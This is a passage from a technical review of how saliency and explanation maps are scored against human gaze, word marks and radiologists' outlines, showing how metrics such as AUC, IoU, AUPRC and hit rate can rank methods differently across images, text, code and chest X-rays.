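| Similarity | Shared area of the two maps, each scaled to sum to 1 | 33% |
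| Information gain | Log-probability at fixated spots, compared with a central blob | 114% |
| Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence | Information lost when the map stands in for the human one | 122% |

Information gain and KL divergence use logarithms, so they heavily penalise a map that gives almost no probability to a spot where people looked. A map that was correct except for its holes therefore scored worse than a uniform one. The earth mover's distance barely changed, because filling the holes only requires moving mass from neighbouring pixels. The eighth metric, shuffled AUC, compares fixated spots with places where people looked in other pictures, so a predictor gains nothing by favouring the centre.

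The metrics also treat false positives differently. Low saliency values in the wrong places hardly affect AUC, but they lower NSS and Pearson correlation. The earth mover's distance can even give a good score to a prediction that falls between two places where people looked, in a spot where nobody looked.

These differences can change which of two maps scores higher. Bylinskii and colleagues predicted viewers' fixations in two ways, with another person's gaze map and with a blob in the centre of every picture. The person's map had the higher Pearson correlation, 0.53 to 0.38, but the blob had the higher similarity, 0.45 to 0.38. The blob also did far better on KL divergence, because one person's map is close to zero in many places where others looked.

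Five of the metrics ranked the programs on a public benchmark fairly similarly, with Spearman correlations of 0.76 to 0.98 between their rankings. KL divergence and information gain agreed with each other but much less with the rest. Bylinskii and colleagues note that the metrics agree much more once researchers adjust every program's blur, scale and preference for the centre. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the form of the maps. Bylinskii and colleagues recommend Pearson correlation or NSS for benchmarks that accept any kind of map.

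### One forecast, several maps

In *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017) go further and show that no map can be best on every metric, even if the true distribution of gaze is known. They separate three things:

- A *model* is a probability density, which gives the chance that a fixation lands at each location.
- A *metric* is a utility function, which gives a map a payoff once the fixations are known.
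- A *map* is the prediction with the highest expected payoff, assuming that the fixations follow the model's density.

The reasoning comes from decision theory. Given the same forecast of a 30 percent chance of rain, one person may carry an umbrella and another may leave it at home, because the first minds getting wet more.

The best map for AUC follows in three steps:

1. Each comparison behind AUC is a guess about which of two locations, *a* and *b*, is the fixated one and which was drawn at random.
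2. In a picture of *N* pixels with density *p*, the probability of drawing *a* as the fixation and *b* at random is p(a)/N. The probability of the reverse is p(b)/N.
3. The better guess is the location with the higher density. A map that orders locations by *p* makes the better guess for every pair, so no other map has a higher expected AUC.

Only the order matters here, so any map with the same order as *p* does equally well.

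Pearson correlation leads to a different map, because researchers compute it against a blurred version of the fixations:

1. Rescale the predicted map and the human map so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is then the average, over all pixels, of the product of their values.
2. The human map depends on which fixations people happen to make. The expected correlation is therefore the average product of the predicted map and the *average* rescaled human map.
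3. Since the predicted map has a fixed standard deviation, this product is largest when the predicted map is proportional to the average rescaled human map.
4. Every fixation is a draw from *p*, so before rescaling, the average human map is *p* blurred by the same amount as the fixations. Kümmerer and colleagues use this blurred density as an approximation, and their simulations show that ignoring the rescaling makes very little difference.

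The two metrics conflict because blurring can change the order of locations. Suppose a fixation lands on an isolated cell with probability 0.4 and on each of three adjoining cells in a row with probability 0.2. The best map for AUC ranks the isolated cell first. If the blur averages each cell with its neighbours on either side, the isolated cell falls to 0.13 while the middle of the three stays at 0.20, so the best map for correlation ranks the middle cell first.

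To illustrate the conflict, Kümmerer and colleagues invented a gaze density and drew 1,000 sets of 100 fixations from it. They derived five maps from the density and scored each on seven metrics. Each map did best on the metrics it was derived for.

| Map derived for | AUC | Pearson correlation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.897 | 0.675 | 0.541 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.892 | 0.939 | 0.824 |
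| Similarity | 0.892 | 0.939 | 0.828 |

The correlation of 0.675 overstates the conflict because Kümmerer and colleagues had equalised the AUC map, spreading its values evenly between the lowest and the highest. The benchmark stored maps as images with few brightness levels, which would otherwise have merged many small values. Equalising keeps the order of the values but discards their relative sizes, which Pearson correlation uses. On real photographs, their best predictor had a correlation of 0.54 with the equalised map, 0.73 with the plain density and 0.81 with the blurred density. The first two maps had an AUC of 0.884 and the blurred one 0.881, so a researcher who had to submit a single map could choose the blurred one and lose almost nothing on AUC.

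### How far the rankings agreed

The real photographs came from a collection of 1,003 pictures, each with fixations from 15 people. Kümmerer and colleagues compared six predictors, and the seven metrics ranked their original maps inconsistently. When each metric was instead applied to the maps derived for it, DeepGaze II came first on all seven, and six metrics gave the same complete order. The seventh, similarity, swapped two predictors whose scores were 0.5721 and 0.5717. Kümmerer and colleagues write that all the rankings agree, which is correct except for this near-tie.

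Turning every predictor into a density was not enough. The Pearson correlations of the two leading programs show why the last step matters:

| Map | SalGAN | DeepGaze II |
|---|---|---|
| Equalised density | 0.536 | 0.544 |
| Plain density | 0.749 | 0.733 |
| Blurred density | 0.765 | 0.807 |

With the plain density, SalGAN has the highest correlation and DeepGaze II has the highest AUC, so the best model still depends on the metric. Blurring helps DeepGaze II more, probably because its density has sharper peaks than the blurred human map.

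The derivations guarantee the best expected score only if the density is correct. In theory, the plain density should have a higher NSS than the blurred map, but for AIM, the weakest of the six programs, the blurred map scored 1.52 and the plain density 1.50, because blurring improved a poor forecast. Five of the six programs also did not produce probabilities, so Kümmerer and colleagues converted those programs' maps by fitting a curve and a preference for the centre to the recorded fixations, using the same photographs on which they then compared the programs. This probably inflated the scores very little, since they fitted only a few dozen numbers on 1,003 photographs, but the agreement partly depends on human data.

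The blurred human map is itself an estimate. *Raising the Ceiling* (Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer, 2026) found that the usual blur of one degree of visual angle is a poor way to predict one person's fixations from those of others. Its method uses a narrow blur where fixations cluster and a wide one where they are sparse. It also mixes in a general preference for the centre and the output of a leading gaze predictor. On one benchmark, the AUC for predicting a new person's fixations from other people's rose from 88.3 to 90.0 percent. The leading predictor scored 89.7 percent, so under the old estimate it had seemed more accurate than a prediction based on other people's fixations.

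AUC and NSS use the fixations directly, so a better estimate changes only their ceiling. For Pearson correlation and KL divergence, it changes the target, so it can change the ranking. Agrawal and colleagues argue that including a gaze predictor is not circular, because it adds information from other pictures. Even so, a target built partly from one program's output could favour similar programs.

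The *MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark* (Kümmerer, Bylinskii and colleagues), the field's main benchmark, has adopted metric-specific maps. When a research team submits a density, the benchmark derives the best map for each metric from it. It scores ordinary maps as they are.

Xia, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments*, took the opposite approach and fitted the metric to people's judgements. They asked 16 people which of two predicted maps looked more like the human one, collected 134,400 answers, and trained a neural network to reproduce them. The resulting metric agreed with people's judgements better than ten existing metrics did. But Kümmerer and colleagues found that a map's appearance depends more on the metric it was made for than on the model that produced it, so people comparing maps by eye can prefer one because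 of the metric it was made for, even when the other comes from a model that predicts better.

### Explanations are not forecasts

The same reasoning would work for overlap metrics if an explainer gave the probability that people would mark each pixel. Suppose it is 0.9 for 10 pixels, 0.4 for another 20, and 0.05 for the remaining 70. People would then mark 20.5 pixels on average. Highlighting only the first 10 pixels gives a precision of 0.90 and a Dice score of about 0.59. Adding the next 20 lowers precision to 0.57 but raises Dice to about 0.67. The smaller mask would therefore be best for precision and the larger one for Dice, and one could derive both from the probabilities without looking at any annotations.

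Most explainers give no such probabilities. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, for example, are not meant to predict which pixels people will mark. A value of 0.4 on a rescaled Grad-CAM map does not mean that 40 percent of annotators would mark the pixel, and many Integrated Gradients scores are negative, so they cannot be probabilities.

Researchers could convert the scores into probabilities by fitting a curve to human marks, as Kümmerer and colleagues did with older gaze predictors. The result would be a forecast of human marks, with the explanation as one input. Adding a preference for the centre would improve this forecast regardless of what the classifier had used. This is a legitimate improvement for a gaze predictor, because people do look at the centre, but it raises an explainer's score without adding any information about the model.

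A more modest substitute is to tune the smoothing and the threshold for each explainer and each metric on annotated images outside the test set. Fairness is a good reason to do this, because comparing Grad-CAM with Integrated Gradients in their usual form pits a smoothed map against an unsmoothed one.

Smoothing a map can change its score a lot. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) tests explainers on grids of pictures, where the scores should fall on the picture that shows the class being explained. Blurring the maps of Integrated Gradients, and of a simpler method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient, greatly improved the results on some networks. On ResNet-18, the simpler method did not improve. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) suggests why blurring helps. In the networks it studies, the contributions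 of individual pixels add up to the output, apart from constant terms, but they are noisy. Blurring combines them into the contribution of a small region.

On this account, smoothing summarises what the explainer found. But it also moves credit to places that had no influence. The 2022 study includes a test in which the other pictures in the grid cannot affect the output. Smoothing lowered the scores in that test because some of the credit leaked across the borders between pictures. Smoothing can therefore bring a map closer to the expected region while making it less faithful to the model.

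### Grading the explainer together with its tuning

A tuned score measures the explainer and its post-processing together. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) tunes much more than a single threshold. Its method learns how to transform and smooth the components of a gradient-based explanation so that the final map resembles human attention. Some of the smoothing accounts for eye-tracker noise, which is unrelated to the network being explained. Better agreement with people may therefore come from modeling human gaze and its measurement well.

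Tuning also changes what researchers can conclude from agreement. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) compares explanation maps from three kinds of image classifier with gaze maps that the classifiers never saw in training, so it can attribute any agreement to what the classifiers learned on their own. If researchers had tuned the explanation maps to match gaze, some of the agreement would come from the tuning.

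*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* shows how much a few annotations can help. It compared methods that locate objects with heat maps, using 5 to 10 annotated pictures per class to choose each method's settings. A simple network trained directly on the same pictures averaged 75.7 over three datasets, while the best tuned heat-map method averaged 64.0. On bird photographs, the scores were 92.0 and 70.8. If the aim were only to match people's marks, it would be better to use the annotations to train a network to predict those marks, although its maps would explain nothing about the original classifier.

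Treating explainers equally therefore means giving each one its best threshold, the same annotated pictures and a comparable search over settings, because a method with an adjustable baseline, smoothing width and threshold has more ways to fit the annotations than one with only a threshold.

### Triangles before and after tuning

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, report results both with and without a tuned threshold. They introduce PiNets, networks that compute a coefficient for every pixel, multiply it by the pixel's value and add up the products to make a prediction. The map of coefficients is the explanation. They compare these maps with Grad-CAM maps on artificial pictures of squares, circles and triangles, where the task is to detect whether a triangle is present. They score the maps against the pixels inside the triangles, which are known because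 the pictures are computer-generated, so no human annotations are involved.

Their detection score is the product of the map's mean value on the triangles and 1 minus its mean value on the rest of the picture. A map with values of 0.5 on the triangles and 0.1 elsewhere scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, while one with 0.9 and 0.05 scores 0.86. Both maps separate the triangles perfectly from the rest of the picture, so both score 1 if values above 0.3 are set to 1 and the others to 0.

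Lobet and Chiaromonte trained 30 networks of each type. On the continuous maps, every kind of PiNet beat Grad-CAM except one with a deliberately inadequate design. With tuned thresholds, the standard PiNet did worse than Grad-CAM, and only enhanced versions did at least as well. The enhancements included averaging ten networks and penalising explanations that changed when the network saw only the pixels it had highlighted. A version trained with 25 correct maps did best.

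Neither comparison is clearly fairer. The continuous score rewards values close to 0 and 1, and the PiNets' final step keeps their coefficients within this range and can easily push them towards either end. Grad-CAM has no such step, so part of its deficit probably reflects the form of its maps, as with the gaze predictors. But a user who sees Grad-CAM's continuous map also sees that haze, and has no triangle outlines to use in choosing a threshold.

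Lobet and Chiaromonte chose the thresholds on the test set. They explain that tuning on the training pictures would have assumed that correct maps were available for those pictures, an assumption they wanted to avoid for most of the networks. With one threshold to fit and 1,000 test pictures, tuning on the test set is unlikely to have inflated the scores much. Still, they could have tuned on half of the test pictures and scored the other half without any additional annotations.

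They also measured how wide a range of thresholds gave good results, which shows how much each method depends on tuning. Grad-CAM and the PiNets both reached moderate scores over a wide range, but Grad-CAM's range for a detection score of at least 0.9 was much narrower. Someone choosing a threshold without correct maps would therefore be more likely to miss it.

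## Whether ranking and overlap scores pick different winners on text and code

Most of the reversals so far came from invented maps or from images. Text and code allow a more direct test, because several studies score the same explanations against the same human marks with more than one metric. In these studies, the top scorer is usually the same across metrics, but the order below it often changes.

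### Six studies and their winners

Two of the studies use HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 English social media posts. Three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal and marked the words that supported the label. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten versions of the language model BERT on these posts and nine on HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Portuguese comments marked by two experts. Each version's attention weights served as its saliency map. In one family of methods, SRA, the model learns to put its attention on the marked words while it learns the labels. In another, MRP, it first learns to predict hidden parts of the human marks. The versions also learn from different marks: majority marks, every word that anyone marked, randomly sampled words, or marks graded by how many people chose each word.

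In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) compared BERT, RoBERTa and ADV-RoBERTa, explaining each with Integrated Gradients and SHAP. They trained ADV-RoBERTa to predict the marked words while ignoring which demographic group a post targets.

*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) is the only recent study that ranks a wide range of explainers on a single model. It tests eight of them on a sentiment classifier, using 2,000 film reviews with marked phrases.

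In *How Do LLMs Read Bug Reports?*, Ehsani, Manotas and colleagues (2026) asked four developers to annotate 25 bug reports each. The developers rated every section from 1 to 5, chose the two most important sections and copied out key phrases. To estimate how much each piece of a report mattered to Qwen3-32B, the researchers removed one piece at a time and measured how much the model's proposed fix changed. They compared successful repairs with failed ones but did not compare explainers.

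*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) studies pruning, which removes parts of a language model to reduce the compute it needs. The study removed up to 16 attention layers from each of five models and used LIME and Kernel SHAP to explain the models' outputs. Four annotators each marked eight texts from each of eight datasets. In each dataset, three texts were common to all four annotators and the other five were different for each, giving 23 different texts per dataset.

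The sixth study, *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2024), compared 12 explainers on 1,138 short Python tasks. Two programmers marked the essential words in each task description, on average 7 of 29.6 words.

| Material | What the study compared | First by a ranking score | First by an overlap score | Did the winner change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
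| Hate speech, English | 10 trained models | SRA, graded marks (AUPRC) | SRA, random words (IOU-F1); SRA, graded marks (token F1) | Yes, with IOU-F1 |
| Hate speech, Portuguese | 9 trained models | SRA, majority marks (AUPRC) | SRA, majority marks (IOU-F1 and token F1) | No |
| Hate speech by demographic group | 3 models | ADV-RoBERTa (AUPRC) | ADV-RoBERTa (IoU after a median cut) | No |
| Film reviews | 8 explainers | SHAP (AUPRC) | SHAP (IOU-F1 and token F1) | No |
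| Bug reports | Successful and failed repairs | Successful repairs (Spearman) | Successful repairs (top sections, precision, recall, F1) | No |
| Pruned models | Full and pruned models | Full models, slightly (AUPRC) | Full models, slightly (F1 and IoU) | No reversal reported |
| Programming tasks (2024) | 12 explainers | Not tested | BERT masking (F1); varies with *k* (Krippendorff's alpha) | Yes, between two agreement scores |

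### Three calculations called IOU-F1

The name IOU-F1 comes from ERASER, the 2019 benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues. ERASER used overlap scores for models that selected words and AUPRC for models that gave every word a weight, so its results could not show whether the two kinds of score would rank the same models differently.

ERASER's IOU-F1 compares whole passages:

1. Compute the IoU of each highlighted passage with each passage that people marked.
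2. Count a match when the IoU is above 0.5.
3. Precision is the share of highlighted passages with a match, and recall is the share of human passages with one. Combine the two into F1.

Suppose an annotator marked one phrase of ten words and another of four, and the model highlights three phrases. The first covers eight of the ten words and no others, so its IoU is 0.8 and it counts as a match. The second covers two of the four words plus two unmarked words, so its IoU is 2/6 and it doesn't match. The third overlaps neither marked phrase. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and IOU-F1 is 0.40.

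Later researchers have used the name IOU-F1 for two other calculations. In an appendix, Muscato and colleagues define it as 2·IoU/(1 + IoU). This is the Dice score, which on any single text equals token F1, the F1 score computed word by word. Talukdar and colleagues use the name for plain IoU, which they compute after highlighting every word that scores at least the median for its post.

The three can differ widely on the same masks. Suppose people marked one phrase of four words in a text of 20:

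| Highlighted passage | ERASER's match | 2·IoU/(1 + IoU) | Plain IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten words, including all four marked words | 0 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Four words, three of them marked | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Papers do not always accurately describe which version of IOU-F1 they used. The appendix formula in Muscato and colleagues' paper would make IOU-F1 and token F1 equal on every post, yet one MRP model scores 0.141 on IOU-F1 and 0.504 on token F1. Plain IoU does not fit either, because a mean IoU of 0.141 allows a mean Dice of at most 0.25. The main text describes a 50 percent match, which is compatible with both scores.

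Dhaini and colleagues also describe a 50 percent match threshold, but their results look more like plain IoU. IOU-F1 and token F1 rank the eight explainers in exactly the same order, even where scores differ only in the fourth decimal place. A 0.5 threshold would be unlikely to preserve such small differences.

### A cut that highlights half the words

A median cut highlights half of the words or slightly more, no matter how few words people marked. IoU cannot exceed the size of the smaller mask divided by the size of the larger, so when people marked less than half of the words, IoU can be at most twice the share they marked. If they marked 10 percent, it can be at most 0.2.

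| Share of words marked | Highest plain IoU | Highest 2·IoU/(1 + IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 19.4% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |

Talukdar and colleagues report that an average of 19.4 percent of words are marked in HateXplain. If that average covers only posts with marks, the highest attainable mean IoU with a median cut is about 0.39. ADV-RoBERTa's IoU of 0.34 would then be close to the maximum, although its AUPRC on the same posts is 0.59 out of 1. With the median cut, IoU depends only on whether the marked words are in the upper half of the list, while AUPRC also depends on how near the top they are.

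Talukdar and colleagues set negative SHAP scores to zero. When more than half the words in a post have a score of zero, the median is also zero, so every word meets the median cutoff. The IoU then equals the share of words that people marked, regardless of how SHAP scored the remaining words.

Even with these defects, both metrics put the three models in the same order:

| Model | AUPRC, Integrated Gradients | IoU, Integrated Gradients | AUPRC, SHAP | IoU, SHAP |
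|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| RoBERTa | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| ADV-RoBERTa | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

Integrated Gradients also scores higher than SHAP for every model on both metrics, though the SHAP figures come from only 1,000 posts and the others from nearly 11,000.

The choice of metric matters more for the study's main question, whether explanations match human marks equally well for posts about different groups. With Integrated Gradients, the AUPRC gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring groups falls from 0.11 for BERT to 0.03 for ADV-RoBERTa, while the IoU gap falls only from 0.05 to 0.03. (Talukdar and colleagues report BERT's AUPRC gap as 0.08, but their group averages differ by 0.11.) The new training method therefore removes most of the disparity in AUPRC but less than half of the disparity in IoU. The ceiling may contribute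 to this difference because it compresses the IoU scores and is lower for groups whose posts contain fewer marked words.

The group with the highest score can also depend on the metric. For BERT with Integrated Gradients, AUPRC is highest on posts about women, while IoU is highest on posts about Arabs. The two groups' IoU scores differ by only 0.01, so this is weak evidence that the metrics favor different groups.

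### First place and the places behind it

On film reviews, SHAP scores clearly highest on AUPRC and on both overlap metrics, IOU-F1 and token F1. The other seven explainers rank differently by AUPRC than by the overlap metrics. For example, multiplying each gradient by its input ranks last by IOU-F1 and token F1 but third by AUPRC. However, the seven have IOU-F1 scores between 0.185 and 0.188, so their order by that metric means little.

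The hate-speech models differ by much more. These six of the ten English versions show the main reversals:

| Model and training marks | IOU-F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRA, randomly sampled words | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.681 |
| SRA, majority marks | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 |
| SRA, graded marks (better of two versions) | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| SRA, every word anyone marked | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.764 |
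| MRP, every word anyone marked | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.239 |
| MRP, majority marks | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.745 |

The change in first place is the less convincing one. The IOU-F1 winner leads the graded version by only 0.027, and Muscato and colleagues used a single random seed, so another training run might reverse their order. The winner is also strange, and if its training words came from anywhere in the post, not just from the words an annotator had marked, its first place would be a reason to distrust IOU-F1.

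The two MRP models give stronger evidence of disagreement. Their token F1 scores are similar, but one scores 0.35 higher on IOU-F1 and the other scores 0.51 higher on AUPRC. An IoU pass mark of 0.5 can produce a large gap in IOU-F1. For example, if each post's marked words are treated as one passage, a model with an IoU of 0.45 on every post never passes and scores 0, although its mean token F1 is 0.62. A model with an IoU of 0.6 on half the posts and 0.1 on the rest scores 0.5, with a mean token F1 of only 0.47.

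The MRP model with an AUPRC of 0.239 may have covered many of the marked words but given its highest weights to unmarked ones.

Across the ten English models, the Pearson correlation is 0.78 between IOU-F1 and token F1, 0.50 between token F1 and AUPRC, and 0.01 between IOU-F1 and AUPRC. The pattern is similar but weaker on the Portuguese comments, where the correlations are 0.90, 0.65 and 0.35, in the same order. On those comments, the SRA model with majority marks ranks first on every score, but one of the graded versions ranks last on both overlap scores and fifth of nine on AUPRC.

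Muscato and colleagues suggest that the Portuguese annotations are less noisy because the annotators agreed more. The average IoU between annotators was 0.35 on English posts and 0.67 on Portuguese ones. An IoU threshold of 0.5 is therefore stricter than the typical agreement between annotators on English posts.

### One mask from several people

The winner can also depend on how the evaluator combines the annotators' marks. Muscato and colleagues give the example of a post attacking supporters of immigration. All three annotators marked four of the words, two annotators marked another two, and one annotator marked three more. An SRA model trained on majority marks highlights the six words that at least two annotators marked, while one trained on graded marks highlights all nine.

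The first model gets a perfect score when only words marked by a majority of annotators count, and the second gets one when every word that anyone marked counts. A graded comparison can instead set each word's human value to the share of annotators who marked it. The score is then the sum of the smaller of the human and model values for each word, divided by the sum of the larger values. This extends IoU to graded values.

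| Human standard | Model trained on majority marks | Model trained on graded marks |
|---|---|---|
| Words that at least two people marked | 1 | 0.67 |
| Words that anyone marked | 0.67 | 1 |
| Share of people who marked each word | 0.76 | 0.70 |

Each model's highlights are the same in all three rows. A majority vote treats the three words that only one person chose as errors, even though that person labelled the post offensive while the other two labelled it hate speech. Counting every mark gives a word chosen by one person the same weight as a word chosen by all three. The graded standard avoids both problems, and here the narrower explanation scores slightly higher under it.

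AUPRC does not resolve whether ranking and overlap scores pick different winners, because it still requires a mask of the words people marked, unless the evaluator weights each word by how many people marked it.

Muscato and colleagues conclude that graded and other less strict marks generally lead to better scores, on both all-or-nothing and graded metrics. The English results partly support this, since a graded version scores highest on token F1 and AUPRC. The Portuguese results on agreement with people don't support it, because majority marks score highest on all three metrics.

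### Five, ten or twenty words of a programming task

Kou and colleagues had difficulty choosing how many words to highlight, so they tried the top 5, 10 and 20. One of their explainers, BERT masking, replaces each word with a substitute that BERT predicts and measures how much the generated code changes. On the code model CodeGen, BERT masking's precision fell from 52 to 42 to 37 percent as the number of highlighted words grew, while its recall rose from 43 to 69 to 91 percent. Its F1 rose from 47 to 52 percent between the top 5 and the top 10, then barely changed.

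Kou and colleagues also used Krippendorff's alpha, which treats the model and the programmers as two annotators and measures their agreement beyond chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, and unlike F1 it gives credit for words that both sides left unmarked. These are averages over five models:

| Explainer | F1 at 5 | F1 at 10 | F1 at 20 | Alpha at 5 | Alpha at 10 | Alpha at 20 |
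|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT masking | 45.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Gradient times input | 38.3% | 47.9% | 49.2% | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Attention in the last layer | 30.9% | 47.2% | 51.4% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| SHAP | 30.6% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The second and third rows use the versions that add up scores while the model writes code. BERT masking leads by F1 at every cut-off. By alpha, it leads only at 5 and is last of the 12 explainers at 20. Kou and colleagues write that BERT masking has the highest alignment on both metrics at 5 and 10, but in their own figures it does not lead by alpha at 10. Gradient times input drops from second by F1 at 5 to eighth at 20.

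Scoring the top 20 words hides most of the differences between explainers on these descriptions. With 7 marked words out of about 30, even a perfect explainer would reach an F1 of only 0.52 at *k* = 20, compared with 0.83 at *k* = 5 and 0.82 at *k* = 10. All 12 explainers score between 0.48 and 0.52 at *k* = 20, while their scores range from 0.24 to 0.46 at *k* = 5.

Under the same description, alpha at 20 could not exceed about 0.14, yet several explainers average 0.24. These explainers probably worked with tokens, and twenty tokens cover less of the text than twenty words do. BERT masking's fall to last place may therefore be partly due to how it divides the text rather than which words it scores as important.

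On GPT-4, with ten words highlighted, BERT masking scores higher than SHAP on F1 (46.0 versus 42.9 percent) but lower on alpha (0.17 versus 0.20). Kou and colleagues could test only these two explainers on GPT-4 because its internal workings are not public.

Kou and colleagues also asked 22 students to judge highlighted descriptions for eight tasks, using CodeGen. The students rated how well each explainer matched their own attention on a scale of 1 to 7, giving SHAP 5.13 and gradient times input 4.59. F1 and alpha had both ranked the two explainers in the opposite order for that model. At ten words, gradient times input scored 49.2 percent on F1 and 0.31 on alpha, compared with 41.1 percent and 0.17 for SHAP.

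### When there is little to rank

In the bug-report study, every score favours successful repairs:

| Agreement with developers | Successful repairs | Failed repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation of sections | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Same top section | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Shared sections in the top two | 1.17 | 0.93 |
| Precision / recall / F1 at 10 | 0.37 / 0.06 / 0.10 | 0.16 / 0.03 / 0.04 |
| Precision / recall / F1 at 20 | 0.42 / 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.18 / 0.05 / 0.08 |

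Only the difference in the top two sections is not statistically significant (p = 0.105). But the section scores had little room to disagree. Developers made 166 top-two choices across the 100 reports instead of the possible 200, so about a third of the reports probably had only one section to choose. Spearman correlation is undefined for a single section. With two sections and no ties, it can only be 1 or −1, and everyone's top two includes both sections. Reports this short provide almost no evidence about whether ranking and overlap would diverge on a longer list, and they may also explain why the top-two score separates the repairs less clearly.

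The phrase scores cover more material but measure only overlap. Their recall is low partly because of the cut-off, since the precision and recall at 20 imply that developers had marked roughly three times as much as the top 20 could cover. Precision rose slightly between 10 and 20, unlike in the programming tasks, so the model's ten highest-ranked items were no more likely to match the developers' phrases than the next ten.

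Tropeano and colleagues also report no conflict between ranking and overlap scores. They computed AUPRC, precision, recall and F1 for the top 10 to 50 percent of words, and IoU after highlighting as many words as people had marked. When they pruned layers, all of these scores stayed broadly stable, with small declines. They conclude that pruning mostly preserves the ranking of the words and therefore its agreement with people's annotations.

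The explanations may have agreed little with the human annotations to begin with. Precision was mostly the same whether the mask held the top 10 percent of words or the top half, as it would be if the ranking were unrelated to the human marks. The annotators often disagreed with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.29 and 0.41 on seven of the eight datasets. Meanwhile, the explanations' faithfulness could change abruptly. Removing one attention layer from Llama-3 left its accuracy on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions at 0.82, but deleting LIME's top words then lowered its confidence by an average of 0.088, compared with 0.384 before.

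## Whether finding the place or covering the full extent counts: chest X-rays

A doctor may want a heat map of a chest X-ray to point to the disease or to show how far it extends. Hit rate measures the first ability and IoU measures the second. Hit rate, also called the pointing game, is the share of cases in which the map's highest-scoring pixel lies inside the region that people marked. It ignores every other pixel and needs no cut-off for which pixels count as highlighted. IoU compares the whole highlighted region with the whole marked region.

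The two measures can disagree on the same image. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) includes a heat map for pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. Its mask has an IoU of only 0.078 with the marked region, but its highest-scoring pixel lies inside that region, so it counts as a hit. On another X-ray, a radiologist's outline of a widened space between the lungs has an IoU of 0.682 with the reference outline, but the single point chosen to represent the finding lies outside the reference, so it counts as a miss.

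### Ten findings and five radiologists

The X-rays come from CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 images from Stanford Hospital. For 668 test images, two radiologists outlined every instance of ten findings, which range from fluid in the lungs to pacemakers and tubes, and these outlines are the ground truth. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings and picked the most representative point of each. Their results show how well experts do on the same test. The outlined images form a dataset called CheXlocalize.

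Saporta and colleagues tested seven explainers: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. They ran all seven on DenseNet121, a convolutional network, and three on two other networks. Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 generally did best by both hit rate and IoU. They then compared this combination with the three radiologists.

| Grad-CAM compared with radiologists | By IoU | By hit rate |
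|---|---|---|
| Findings where it was significantly worse | 5 | 7 |
| Findings with no significant difference | 3 | 3 |
| Findings where it was significantly better | 2 | 0 |
| Average shortfall | 24.0% | 29.4% |
| Shortfall on lung lesions, its worst finding | 76.2% | 65.9% |

Saporta and colleagues note that the average gap is larger by hit rate than by IoU, but the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap a good deal (18.2 to 29.6 percent for IoU and 23.1 to 35.5 percent for hit rate). The two findings on which Grad-CAM beat the radiologists, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), are better evidence that the metrics disagree.

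Grad-CAM's IoU on consolidation was 128 percent higher than the radiologists', or about 2.3 times as high. An earlier version of the study reported the lead as 56 percent, apparently because it divided the same difference by Grad-CAM's score instead of the radiologists'. Percentages of the radiologists' score make leads look bigger than shortfalls, because a shortfall cannot exceed 100 percent. As a ratio, the gap was larger on lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's IoU was 76 percent lower than the radiologists', which means theirs was about 4.2 times as high.

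### How a heat map can beat a radiologist

Radiologists often disagree about where consolidation is. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) reports that on this benchmark the radiologists' representative point for consolidation fell inside the reference outline 51 percent of the time, the lowest hit rate of all ten findings. Grad-CAM's lead on consolidation means that it agreed with one group of radiologists better than another group did, which is weak evidence that it found the disease better than an expert would.

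For atelectasis, by contrast, the radiologists' hit rate was 87 percent. They mostly agreed on the location, so their low IoU must come largely from disagreement about the extent. A broad heat map can do well here, because covering the whole region plus some healthy tissue can give a higher IoU than outlining only the most obvious part, even if the map's peak lies in the healthy tissue. Saporta and colleagues found that the heat maps' masks tended to be much larger than the experts' outlines.

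Experts who agree completely about a diagnosis can still have a low IoU because they outline the same finding differently. If one radiologist draws a circle with a radius of 10 pixels around a nodule and another draws one with a radius of 13 around the same centre, the IoU is 100/169, or 0.59. With radii of 100 and 103 pixels, the same three-pixel gap gives 0.94. On the X-rays, the radiologists' highest mean IoU for any finding was 0.72, for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), which is large and easy to locate.

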